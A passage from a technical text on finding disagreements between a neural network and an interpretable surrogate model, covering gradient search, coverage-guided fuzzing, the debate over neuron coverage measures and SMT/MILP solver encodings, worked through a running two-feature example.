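A negative margin means disagreement. Each step moves against the gradient of the margin and then clips every feature to the bounds of the box. The user repeats the attack for every leaf.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the standard robustness problem for neural networks in the same form, with a small box around a data point in place of the leaf region. Existing attack software therefore needs few changes. One is to make the step size for each feature proportional to the leaf's width along that feature, because a leaf may span the whole range of one feature and only a hundredth of the range of another.

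With ten leaves, 20 restarts per leaf and 50 steps per run, one full check takes up to 10,000 gradient computations. If the learner then corrects a single leaf, the next check can focus on the leaves that changed, but if it refits the whole tree, the check has to start over. In a rule list, a point that satisfies one rule's condition may already have triggered an earlier rule, and step 7 catches these cases.

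### Two small cases

Suppose a network assigns class 1 to points in the unit square where $g(x) = 1.95 - x_1 - x_2$ is positive, and its surrogate always outputs class 1. The models disagree in a triangle at the corner (1, 1) with legs of 0.05 and an area of 0.00125, so random sampling needs 800 draws on average to find a counterexample. Gradient search can treat the surrogate as a tree with one leaf, so it only has to minimize $g$. The downhill direction is (1, 1) everywhere. If each step adds 0.1 to both features and clips them at 1, the search reaches the corner within ten steps from any starting point. The same would hold with ten or a thousand features, where random sampling would almost never find a counterexample.

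In the running example, $g(x) = x_1 - 0.5 - 20\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.9)$, and the tree outputs class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5. The disagreements lie in the right-hand leaf, so the oracle minimizes $g$ there. Wherever $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1.9, the max term is zero and the gradient of $g$ is (1, 0). A run from (0.8, 0.4) therefore moves left, away from the corner, until it stops at the leaf's edge, $x_1 = 0.5$. The network and the tree both output class 0 there, so step 7 rejects the point.

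Where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.9, the gradient is (−19, −20) and the downhill direction points to the corner. From (0.95, 0.96), one step with $\alpha = 0.001$ reaches (0.969, 0.98), where $g$ is −0.51 and the models disagree. But starting points with $x_1 + x_2 > 1.9$ fill only 1% of the leaf region.

Random restarts would need 100 runs on average to find a disagreement, and 299 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Plain sampling inside the same leaf needs 169 draws on average. Since each failed run may take dozens of gradient computations, sampling takes less computation here. In the ten-dimensional version of the example, good starting points make up about $5.5 \times 10^{-17}$ of the leaf, and neither method has a realistic chance of finding a disagreement.

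The two cases differ because of the ReLU. While a ReLU is off, its output is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradient at most starting points gives no information about the disagreement in the corner. Gradient search works very well when the network's response changes steadily across the domain, but poorly when a disagreement depends on a unit that is off almost everywhere.

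### Why "none found" is weak evidence

Havens and colleagues expect PGD to find a bad point efficiently. But ruling out bad points requires the global optimum of the objective, and PGD has no strong theoretical guarantee of reaching it. They recommend random restarts as a heuristic.

Zhou and colleagues showed that even an extensive search can miss many counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 input values each, to misclassify a few chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, along with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The search missed 206 of the planted counterexamples. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, in boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural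 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included problems of this kind to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

The researchers kept only the points that survived the attacks, so the result doesn't measure how often PGD misses naturally occurring disagreements. But a refinement loop applies a similar filter. It repairs the disagreements PGD finds and leaves the rest, so after many rounds the remaining ones are mostly those that PGD is bad at finding. If PGD finds nothing late in the loop, that is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of restarts, and a loop that relies on PGD still needs a different kind of check at the end.

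### Switching on inactive neurons

A search can also try to activate the parts of the network that are off. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built a tool that does this while looking for inputs on which several networks disagree. It starts from an input that all of them assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network, $F_j$, at random and one neuron, $n$, that no test has yet activated, and climbs the joint objective

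$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output. The first two terms lower network $j$'s probability for class $c$ while keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The last term raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated. If the surrogate is differentiable, the same formula applies to the surrogate and the original network.

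The tool modifies the gradient before each step to keep the inputs realistic. For photographs, it can brighten or darken the whole image or cover parts of it with rectangles. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components, so that the altered app still works.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 inputs each time. They found between 789 disagreements, for one detector of malicious PDF files, and 2,000, for each of the Android malware detectors. On average, the tool found one disagreement per second on a laptop.

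The coverage term had a modest and somewhat ambiguous effect. In three runs on handwritten digits, it increased neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about 10 to 14%. The researchers report greater diversity because the average distance between each new image and its starting image rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in one run and from 170.8 to 182.7 in another. This shows that the search moved further, but it doesn't show that the new images differed more from one another.

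In the running example, a term of this kind solves the problem. The term has to use the value inside the max, because a ReLU's output is flat while the unit is off. Minimizing $g(x) - 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1.9)$ gives a downhill direction of (1, 2) while the unit is off, which leads to the corner from every starting point in the leaf. With a weight below 1, most runs would still end at the left edge. In a network with thousands of neurons, however, nobody knows in advance which one hides a disagreement.

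Pei and colleagues also measured how the search slows down as two models become more alike. They compared a small digit classifier with variants trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the tool needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images, it needed 616 steps, and with a difference of one image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. As its surrogate improves, a refinement loop probably faces the same slowdown.

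### Training a generator to find disagreements

PGD starts afresh for every counterexample, which becomes slow when the learner needs millions of them. In adversarial distillation, researchers instead train a second network, a generator, to turn random noise into inputs on which a "student" network disagrees with its "teacher". The student then trains on those inputs, and the two steps alternate:

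$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student, $G$ the generator, $z$ the noise and $D$ a measure of disagreement. This is a refinement loop in which the oracle learns from its earlier searches.

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, used gradient search to copy image classifiers without any real images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original network (the teacher) was 94.7% accurate and the copy (the student) was 83.7% accurate. On photographs of house numbers, the student reached 94.1%, close to the 95.9% of a student trained on the teacher's outputs for all 73,000 real training images.

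They also checked agreement near decision boundaries. They changed real test images step by step until the student assigned each one to a new class, and recorded the probability that each model gave to that class along the way. On house numbers, the probability from the student trained with the generator differed from the teacher's by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.64 for a student trained on real images. The generator-trained student was slightly less accurate on ordinary images but matched the teacher much more closely across the boundaries.

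Truong and colleagues adapted the method to models that return only class probabilities, estimating the gradients as described above. They reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, compared with 95.5% for the original model. On house numbers, they reached 95.2% with 2 million queries. Random noise alone had produced a house-number classifier with 84% accuracy, so the guided search added about 11 points.

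These experiments show that gradients can supply useful counterexamples in large numbers, but the students were neural networks with at least 200,000 weights. A ten-leaf tree can't fit millions of corrections, and for a tree surrogate a few well-separated counterexamples are more useful than a generator. The experiments also mostly measured accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity.

### Text and other discrete inputs

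A small step along the gradient changes a pixel slightly, but a word such as "bank" can't be changed slightly because words are discrete. The simplest fix is to round each step to a whole number, as Pei and colleagues did for discrete features. Researchers have tried more elaborate methods for text.

One approach is to use the gradient to find candidate changes, then choose among them by exact evaluation. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) does this to test whether one language model derives from another. At each position in a text, the gradient of the first model ranks the possible replacement tokens (words or parts of words). The algorithm then runs both models on the best candidates and keeps the text with the largest difference between their probabilities for a target token. Only one of the models has to be differentiable, so the method should also work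 with an automaton surrogate, using the network's gradient to rank replacements and running both models on the best ones.

Another approach is to search over mixtures of words. *MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021) trains a language model to fill in blanks in a text to make teacher and student disagree. The model produces real words, but during training the gradient passes through a smooth approximation of the choice between them. The method works on the text itself because two language models usually represent words by different vectors, so a small step in one model's vectors has no counterpart in the other's. On a standard collection of language tasks, the student's average score was 82.6, compared with 80.8 for ordinary distillation.

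*DriftScope* (2026) applies a similar relaxation to image generators. It optimizes a prompt to find the words that an original model and its fine-tuned version treat most differently. Its objective compares the models' internal attention maps rather than their images, so a user who cares about outputs would still have to generate and compare images.

### Which disagreements gradient search favours

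A run that stops at the first disagreement has only just crossed a decision boundary, so its counterexamples are mostly borderline cases. This partly reflects where real disagreements are concentrated. *AtomEx* (2026) compares image classifiers with readable scorecards. On images that the classifier rejected by a wide margin, the two agreed 99 to 100% of the time. On images that it rejected more narrowly, they agreed 51 to 80% of the time, although that group had only 18 images. If borderline cases don't matter to the auditor, the objective should require a minimum margin from the network, as in the third measure of disagreement described earlier.

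Gradient search also tends to return the same counterexample repeatedly. In the first small case, if the steps are tiny and each run stops at the first disagreement, about 90% of runs from random starting points end at either (0.95, 1) or (1, 0.95), because they hit an edge of the square and follow it. If the runs continue to the lowest value of $g$, they all end at (1, 1). Pei and colleagues warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of a test's quality, since tiny changes to one image can produce many disagreements with the same cause.

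Generators have a similar weakness. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) notes that the usual objective does not directly encourage varied classes, although Micaelli and Storkey found the classes nearly balanced in their experiments. The problem can be severe with text. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a generator without extra training produced only repeated common words, and the student reached 56.3% accuracy. Pre-training the generator and adding a second term to its objective made the text more varied, though still nonsensical, and raised accuracy to 65.1%.

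For a tree, a simple defence is to keep only one or two counterexamples per leaf in each round, and to drop any that lie very close to an earlier one. The objective can also discourage repeats and implausible inputs directly:

$$J(x) + \beta \log \hat p(x) + \gamma \min\Big(r,\; \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert\Big).$$

Here $\hat p$ is a density fitted to stored data, and $C$ is the set of counterexamples found so far. The last term rewards distance from these counterexamples, up to a limit $r$. A large $\beta$ confines the search to typical inputs, where random sampling already works well, so a small starting value is best.

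The density term matters because nothing in a plain disagreement objective rewards realistic inputs. Micaelli and Storkey's generator produced coarse textures early in training, and after about a tenth of the training most of its images were fine patterns that meant little to a person. A stricter remedy is to search only among inputs that are plausible according to a separate model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients to search the noise inputs of an image generator trained on real data. They found four times as many disagreements as a mutation-based tool did with the same budget. For text, Rashid and colleagues replaced only about 30% of the words in real sentences, which kept the results closer to natural language.

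A large disagreement on a realistic input may still be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* ranked the points where two language models differed most and found mainly low-level differences, such as one model formatting options as headings and the other using bold type.

Where gradients vanish, restarts help but penalties don't. Restarts are particularly useful if some begin from stored inputs, since rare but real cases may already activate a unit that is inactive elsewhere. Using logits instead of probabilities avoids the flat regions where a confident model's probabilities barely change. Evaluating both models at every random starting point before the first gradient step is also worthwhile. This takes one query per run and would find a disagreement at about one start in 169 in the right-hand leaf of the running example.

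## Mutating inputs under coverage guidance

Coverage-guided fuzzing doesn't need a gradient, so it can make progress in the running example even while the hidden unit is off. It keeps each mutated input that reaches a new internal state and mutates it further. The method comes from software testing, where fuzzers keep any input that makes a program run a new part of its code. A neural network runs much the same code on every input, so *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) measures coverage on neuron values instead.

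### The fuzzing loop

1. Fill a pool with seed inputs, usually stored data on which the two models agree.
2. Choose an input from the pool.
3. Mutate it. For numbers, add a little random noise and clip the result to the input domain. For text, delete, insert or replace a character.
4. Run both models on the mutant and record the network's internal values.
5. If the outputs differ, return the mutant as a counterexample.
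6. Otherwise, compare its internal values with those of earlier inputs. Add the mutant to the pool if it reached a new state, and discard it if not.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 applies to every mutant, including those that step 6 would discard. For step 2, Odena and Goodfellow found that choosing uniformly at random worked acceptably, but favouring recent additions was faster.

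Each mutant takes one query, compared with two or three for a gradient, but the coverage check can take longer than the query. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) found that tests guided by existing measures spent over 80% of their time computing coverage. Rewriting the computation as matrix operations made it more than 100 times faster.

### Three definitions of a new state

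Neuron coverage, the measure from DeepXplore, counts a neuron as active once its value on some test exceeds a threshold $t$. If $a_n(x)$ is the value of neuron $n$ on input $x$, $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ is the set of tests, then

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

A mutant counts as new if it activates a neuron that no earlier input has activated. This measure saturates quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits cover close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons, so few later mutants can count as new.

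K-multisection coverage is finer. It takes the range of values that each neuron had on the training data, cuts the range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests have reached:

$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of sections reached}}{k\,|N|}.$$

TensorFuzz treats the neurons together. It stores the vector of activations $a(s)$ for each input $s$ in the pool $S$, and counts a mutant as new if its own vector is far from all of them:

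$$\min_{s \in S} \lVert a(x) - a(s) \rVert_2 > L.$$

The user sets the distance $L$. If it is too small, almost every mutant counts as new and the pool fills with near-copies, but if it is too large, the pool stops growing. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits or the layer before them.

### Fuzzing the running example

Mutation starts from the single seed (0.80, 0.45), where both models output class 1. The value inside the max, $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.9$, is −0.65 at this seed. Each mutation adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to both features and clips them to the unit square.

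Neuron coverage records only whether the hidden unit is on. One mutation can raise $z$ by at most 0.2, so no mutant of the seed switches the unit on. Since none of these mutants adds coverage, the fuzzer discards them all. The pool never grows, so the search never reaches the corner.

We now divide the range of $z$, from −1.9 to 0.1, into 20 bins of width 0.1. The mutant (0.84, 0.52) has $z = -0.54$, which falls in a new bin, so the fuzzer keeps it and can mutate it again. Seven such steps lead to the last bin, the triangle where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.9, and disagreements make up 59% of that triangle. From the middle of a bin, about 28% of mutants land in a higher one, so a fuzzer that always mutated the input with the highest $z$ would need roughly 25 mutants to reach the last bin. Even at (0.92, 0.93), one bin before the last, about 19% of mutants are disagreements.

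But the coverage measure does not favor higher values of $z$. A mutant with $z = -0.75$ also reaches a new bin and joins the pool. If the fuzzer chooses uniformly from a pool that spreads in both directions, the climb takes several times as long and may no longer be faster than uniform sampling, which needs about 338 draws.

With ten features, the whole search should take thousands or tens of thousands of queries, whereas uniform sampling would take about 19,000 years. A random seed starts about 50 bins below the top, and the fuzzer climbs one bin at a time. Clipping helps near the end because it sets many features to exactly 1. If every feature of a kept input is 0.985, about 1% of its mutants are disagreements.

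This result depends on where the bins are. Like DeepXplore's coverage term, they have to use the value inside the max rather than the unit's output. If the training data never bring $z$ above −0.3, standard k-multisection coverage has no sections beyond that point. TensorFuzz's test fails here if it tracks only the final score, which doesn't depend on $x_2$ while the unit is off. In a real network, with thousands of neurons and many sections for each, most mutants reach a new section somewhere, and the pool fills with inputs unrelated to the disagreement.

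### Early comparisons on compressed networks

The best-known measurements, from 2018 to 2022, compare a network with a compressed copy of itself rather than with a readable surrogate. Disagreements with a compressed copy are much harder to find. Random sampling finds a disagreement with a 97%-faithful tree in about 33 draws, while a compressed copy may agree with the original on an entire test set. The results are therefore most relevant to the late rounds of a refinement loop, when common disagreements are gone.

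Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer, which could change each pixel by at most 0.4, found disagreements near 70% of the images they tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. In another test, they planted a numerical fault in a classifier. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten of its runs, each with 100,000 samples.

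DiffChaser, a tool from 2019, uses a genetic algorithm instead of coverage. It mutates one image into a pool, repeatedly combines members of the pool, and favours images on which one of the models is unsure of its answer. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, argue that this is a poor guide because it doesn't measure the difference between the models. Their own tool, DFLARE, makes one mutant at a time and keeps it if the following score does not fall:

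$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x) - p_s(x)|}{\delta} + O(x).$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities that the two models give to their top class. $O(x)$ is 1 if the pair of output vectors is unlike any earlier pair, and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.001$, a new pair of outputs counts as much as a probability gap of 0.001.

On one pruned image classifier with 500 starting images, DFLARE needed 73,320 queries (about 147 per image) and 8.9 minutes, while DiffChaser needed 2,370,800 queries (about 4,742 per image) and 6.1 hours. Over 21 pairs of models, DFLARE averaged 25 queries per disagreement and found one from every starting image. DiffChaser averaged 3,643 queries per disagreement, and on the three largest models it found one from only 12 to 21% of the images.

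Tian and colleagues also altered between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks and searched for inputs on which the altered networks disagreed with the originals. DFLARE needed more queries when they altered fewer weights. DeepXplore was similarly slower when the models it compared were more alike.

### What coverage adds to mutation

Each of these tools combines random changes, a rule for which inputs to keep, and a set of allowed mutations, so comparing two whole tools doesn't show which part made the difference. Odena and Goodfellow describe their random search only briefly. If it mutated only the original images, it may have failed as much because it didn't build on earlier mutants as because it lacked coverage guidance.

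*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) kept coverage guidance but changed the search. It looks for combinations of image changes, such as blur, contrast and rotation, using seven algorithms modelled on swarms and similar natural processes. With equal numbers of test cases, TensorFuzz found 8 disagreements between a digit classifier and its 16-bit version from one set of starting images and 17 from a larger set. The seven algorithms found between 24 and 71 from the first set and between 66 and 136 from the second. Both tools use coverage as a guide (neuron coverage in DeepEvolution, activation coverage in TensorFuzz), so most of the gain probably came from the richer mutations and the better search.

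The cleanest test is in *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022), which ran the same search with two guides. One was the difference between the output probabilities of the original network and its 8-bit copy. The other was the difference between the sets of k-multisection sections that an input reached in each network. The inputs were satellite-style images with over a hundred colour bands, from an urban scene and a farming scene. The table gives the share of generated inputs on which the two networks disagreed.

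| Scene and time of compression | Guided by outputs | Guided by neuron sections |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, after training | 22.5% | 9.6% |
| Urban, during training | 21.2% | 7.4% |
| Farming, after training | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming, during training | 18.2% | 9.8% |

The search found about two to eight times as many successful sets of image changes when guided by outputs as when guided by neuron sections. Guidance by neuron sections spread the search only slightly more widely, with an average distance of 602 between two successful sets, compared with 572. It also needs neurons in both models, so it can't be used if either is a tree.

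Haj Yahmed and colleagues also report large gains over random sampling. Between 3 and 24% of the inputs their guided search generated produced disagreements, compared with at most about 1% of random samples. Much of that gain came from staying within the limits on distortion, since about 70% of the guided inputs passed the image-quality check but only 3 to 4% of the random ones did. Among inputs that passed, the disagreement rate in one setting was roughly 32% for the guided search and 29% for random sampling, although in other settings the guided search's rate was several times higher. Their tool found disagreements starting from 27 or 41% of images, depending on the search algorithm, compared with 11% for DiffChaser. DiffChaser was still faster to its first disagreement on one of the two network designs.

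Rewarding novelty does help when the novelty is in the models' outputs. When Tian and colleagues removed this reward, the term $O(x)$, from DFLARE's score, the success rate fell from 100% to 83%, and the number of queries rose by a factor of 55 on average. The factor was between 63 and 193 on digit classifiers but never above 7 on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the compressed digit classifiers were so close to the originals that the difference in outputs was almost flat, and the reward for new outputs kept the search moving. Choosing the type of mutation cleverly rather than at random saved only about 5% of queries.

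A sensible default for a refinement loop is to guide mutation by the difference between the network's and the surrogate's outputs, with a small bonus for novel outputs. If the surrogate is a tree, the margin that gradient search minimizes in each leaf can serve as the difference. This default would still fail on the running example, because neither the margin nor the novelty of the outputs depends on $x_2$ while the unit is off, so some runs should also record hidden values.

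### The dispute over coverage measures

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness in 100 image classifiers, 75 of which they had retrained on adversarial examples. Most coverage measures had no significant correlation with robustness, although researchers had first hoped that a well-covered network would also be reliable. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of the smallest input change that flips a network's answer. Retraining on tests that raised coverage did not reliably make a network more robust. The study provides little evidence about whether coverage can guide a search, but it undermines using a coverage score as a sign of quality.

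Yuan and colleagues compared the coverage of many noisy copies of 100 test images with that of a full test set of varied images. Under most older measures, the largest set of noisy copies had the highest coverage. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full test set of 10,000 images raised k-multisection coverage by 8.5 percentage points over the training data, while 10,000 noisy copies raised it by 27. A fuzzer guided by such a measure can be rewarded for adding noise to the same few seeds.

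They proposed a replacement called neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\big|,$$

where layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons. It has no thresholds to set, and it ranked the full test set above the noisy copies. Yuan and colleagues also report that fuzzing guided by NLC exposed more varied errors and produced more natural inputs.

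Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage measure because adding tests can lower it. For example, if a neuron has the values 10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one test set changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. In one network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total score.

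They also dispute the ranking of test sets. Noisy copies of an image may look alike to a person but vary in how the network responds to them, and 100 well-chosen images can represent most of the variety in a full test set. This weakens the evidence that NLC measures diversity better than competing metrics.

Most of these objections matter less for an oracle, which only has to decide whether to keep a mutant. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can guide automatic test generation, and they call the guided-mutation experiment properly designed. But an oracle can't treat high coverage as a reason to accept the surrogate. Even in the running example, the fuzzer can fill all 20 bins without finding a disagreement, because the surrogate and the network agree on 41% of the last bin.

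The newest evidence on coverage in language models is discouraging. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested older and newer coverage measures on several kinds of transformer. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than noisy inputs did. Guiding test generation with neuron-level coverage increased the number of adversarial samples by 3 to 5%. Coverage did usually track simple diversity, but that is a small benefit for the amount of computation it requires on a large transformer.

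### Which disagreements fuzzing favours

A fuzzer finds disagreements near its seeds. When Ben Braiek and Khomh increased the number of seed images from 50 to 100, their searches found about twice as many misclassified images, although neuron coverage rose by only a few percentage points. For a tree surrogate, choosing seeds from every leaf and including some rare records is worthwhile, because a group with no seed may get no tests. The limit of one or two counterexamples per leaf can also apply to each seed.

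The mutations determine which inputs count as plausible. White noise produces speckled photographs and, in a table, impossible records like those in Burger's census experiment. Haj Yahmed and colleagues worked with two imaging specialists to imitate real sensor faults, such as lost lines and missing colour bands, and rejected images that had lost too much information. For a table, an equivalent mutation would change linked columns together or copy a group of values from another record. Restricting the mutations in this way means the fuzzer will miss any disagreement that they can't produce.

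Coverage guidance adds a preference for unusual activations, whether or not they matter. A mutant that drives an irrelevant neuron to a new value gets the same reward as one that approaches a decision boundary. In the running example, the unusual state happens to hide the error, but in general the rarest activations may come from inputs that no user will submit.

Fuzzing works with trees, text and networks with integer weights. If the search uses only outputs, as DFLARE's does, it needs no more access to the network than random sampling does.

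### Covering the surrogate's leaves and rules

The measures so far are all computed from the network's internals. A tree surrogate allows a simpler measure, the share of its leaves that at least one test has reached. For a fixed tree, leaf coverage never falls when someone adds tests, doesn't depend on their order, and has a maximum of 100%. Kim and colleagues find that NLC lacks these three properties. Auditors can also understand leaf coverage, since full coverage means that the tests have tried every rule at least once. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes network measures that follow neurons across several layers, but the resulting paths are much harder to read than a tree's branches.

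Leaf coverage alone is a weak guide. A ten-leaf tree needs only ten inputs for full coverage, and the oracle can reach any leaf directly by sampling in its box. Leaf coverage is more useful when combined with the network's state. In the running example, the fuzzer could keep a mutant whenever it reaches a new pair of leaf and bin of $z$. Inputs in each of the two leaves can reach 15 bins, so there are 30 pairs to fill, and a bin already reached in one leaf still counts as new in the other. With ten leaves and thousands of neurons there are too many pairs, so it makes sense to track only a few neurons or a single layer.

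Pairs of leaf and network class are even simpler. With ten leaves and three classes there are 30 pairs. In ten of them the network's class matches the leaf's, and an input that reaches any of the other 20 is a counterexample. The unreached pairs become the targets of the next search, although some may be impossible to reach.

Testing the tree's splits is also worthwhile. Each test takes an input just below a split's threshold and moves only that feature just above it. If the tree's answer changes and the network's does not, they disagree on at least one of the two inputs. This takes two queries per pair and quickly exposes a misplaced threshold. It would not expose the corner in the running example, where the tree has no split.

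## Asking an SMT or MILP solver

A solver works from the network's weights instead of trying inputs, so it can find the corner in the running example without a lucky draw, a useful gradient or a good seed. It needs full access to the weights but queries the network only to check each answer. The main drawback is computing time, which ranges from milliseconds to impractically long.

### Turning the question into a formula

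The formula describes the network $f$, the surrogate $s$ and the difference between their outputs. For an input domain $X$, it reads

$$\exists\, x \in X:\quad y = f(x) \;\wedge\; t = s(x) \;\wedge\; y \text{ and } t \text{ differ}.$$

The query is the negation of what the user hopes to prove. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the surrogate and the network agree on the whole domain.

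In an ordinary ReLU network, everything except the ReLUs is linear. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, write each unit $h = \max(0, z)$ as a choice between two cases:

$$(z \ge 0 \wedge h = z) \;\vee\; (z < 0 \wedge h = 0).$$

In the running example, the tree outputs class 1 wherever $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, so a disagreement in that leaf has to satisfy this formula together with

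$$0.5 < x_1 \le 1, \quad 0 \le x_2 \le 1, \quad z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.9, \quad x_1 - 0.5 - 20h \le 0.$$

An SMT solver picks a case for each ReLU and checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they don't, it records which choices conflicted so that it can skip other combinations that contain them.

Most SMT solvers can't handle exponentials, which rules out activations such as the sigmoid unless the user replaces them with a piecewise linear version. The softmax at the end of a classifier isn't a problem under the top-class measure, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

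### One binary variable per ReLU

A MILP solver has no "or", so a binary variable $a$ has to record whether the unit is on. If $z$ always lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le U a, \quad h \le z - L(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When $a = 1$, the constraint $h \le z - L(1-a)$ becomes $h \le z$, and the encoding also requires $h \ge z$, so $h = z$. When $a = 0$, the constraint $h \le Ua$ becomes $h \le 0$, and the encoding also requires $h \ge 0$, so $h = 0$.

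The solver starts by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve, and its optimum bounds the true one. If $a$ comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one with $a = 0$ and one with $a = 1$, and drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best answer so far.

Tight bounds $L$ and $U$ help a lot because they bring the relaxed problem closer to the real one. A unit also needs no binary variable if its bounds show that it is always on or always off. The simplest way to compute the bounds is to propagate the range of each input through the network layer by layer.

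### One problem per leaf

The tree could have binary variables of its own, but it is simpler to take one leaf at a time, as in gradient search. In a leaf with box $B$ and class $c$, the solver computes for each other class $j$

$$\max_{x \in B \cap X} \; f_j(x) - f_c(x).$$

A positive maximum means that the network scores class $j$ higher than the tree's answer somewhere in the leaf. Ten leaves and three classes give 20 problems, which can run in parallel. When the learner corrects one leaf, the proofs for the others remain valid. The leaf's box also narrows the range of every input, which tightens $L$ and $U$.

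Other surrogates take more work to encode. For a rule list, the constraints for each rule must also exclude inputs that trigger an earlier rule. To compare an automaton with a recurrent network, the user must fix a maximum sequence length and repeat the network's constraints for each symbol in the sequence, so the number of binary variables grows with the length.

### Solving the running example

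Over the unit square, $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.9$ lies between −1.9 and 0.1. In the left leaf, where $x_1$ is at most 0.5, $z$ can't exceed −0.4, so the ReLU is always off and needs no binary variable. The highest score is 0, which confirms that the models agree there.

In the right-hand leaf, the solver has to minimize $x_1 - 0.5 - 20h$ subject to

$$0.5 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad 0 \le x_2 \le 1, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le 0.1a, \quad h \le z + 1.9(1-a),$$

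with a single binary variable $a$. If $a = 0$, the score is $x_1 - 0.5$ and its minimum is 0. If $a = 1$, the score is $37.5 - 19x_1 - 20x_2$ and its minimum is −1.5, at (1, 1). The solver therefore returns (1, 1), where the network outputs class 0 and the tree outputs class 1.

Tight bounds can save the solver from branching, even in this small problem. With $L = -1.9$, the relaxed problem is minimized along the leaf's whole top edge, including (0.6, 1), where the network's true score is 0.1 and the models agree, so the solver may have to branch. But $z$ can't fall below −1.4 inside this leaf, and with $L = -1.4$ the relaxed problem has its only minimum at (1, 1), with $a = 1$, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

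MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the leaf includes its left edge, $x_1 = 0.5$, where the score is exactly 0 and both models output class 0. A query for any point with a score of at most 0 could return (0.5, 0.3), which is not a disagreement. If the data have three decimal places, the user can avoid this by starting the leaf at 0.501.

The ten-dimensional version, where uniform sampling would take about 19,000 years, adds eight continuous variables but still has only one binary variable. The same two cases give a minimum of −1.5 at the corner where every feature is 1. The solver's work depends mainly on how many ReLUs can switch, and not directly on the volume of the disagreement region.

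### Counterexample, proof or timeout

After the careful correction, the tree also outputs class 0 where both features exceed 0.962. Solving one problem for each of its four leaves gives the following results.

| Leaf | Tree's class | Network's most contrary score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0.5$ | 0 | 0, along $x_1 = 0.5$ | Agreement proved |
| $0.5 < x_1 \le 0.962$ | 1 | −0.778, at (0.962, 1) | Counterexample |
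| $x_1 > 0.962$, $x_2 \le 0.962$ | 1 | −0.740, at (1, 0.962) | Counterexample |
| $x_1 > 0.962$, $x_2 > 0.962$ | 0 | −0.018, at (0.962, 0.962) | Agreement proved |

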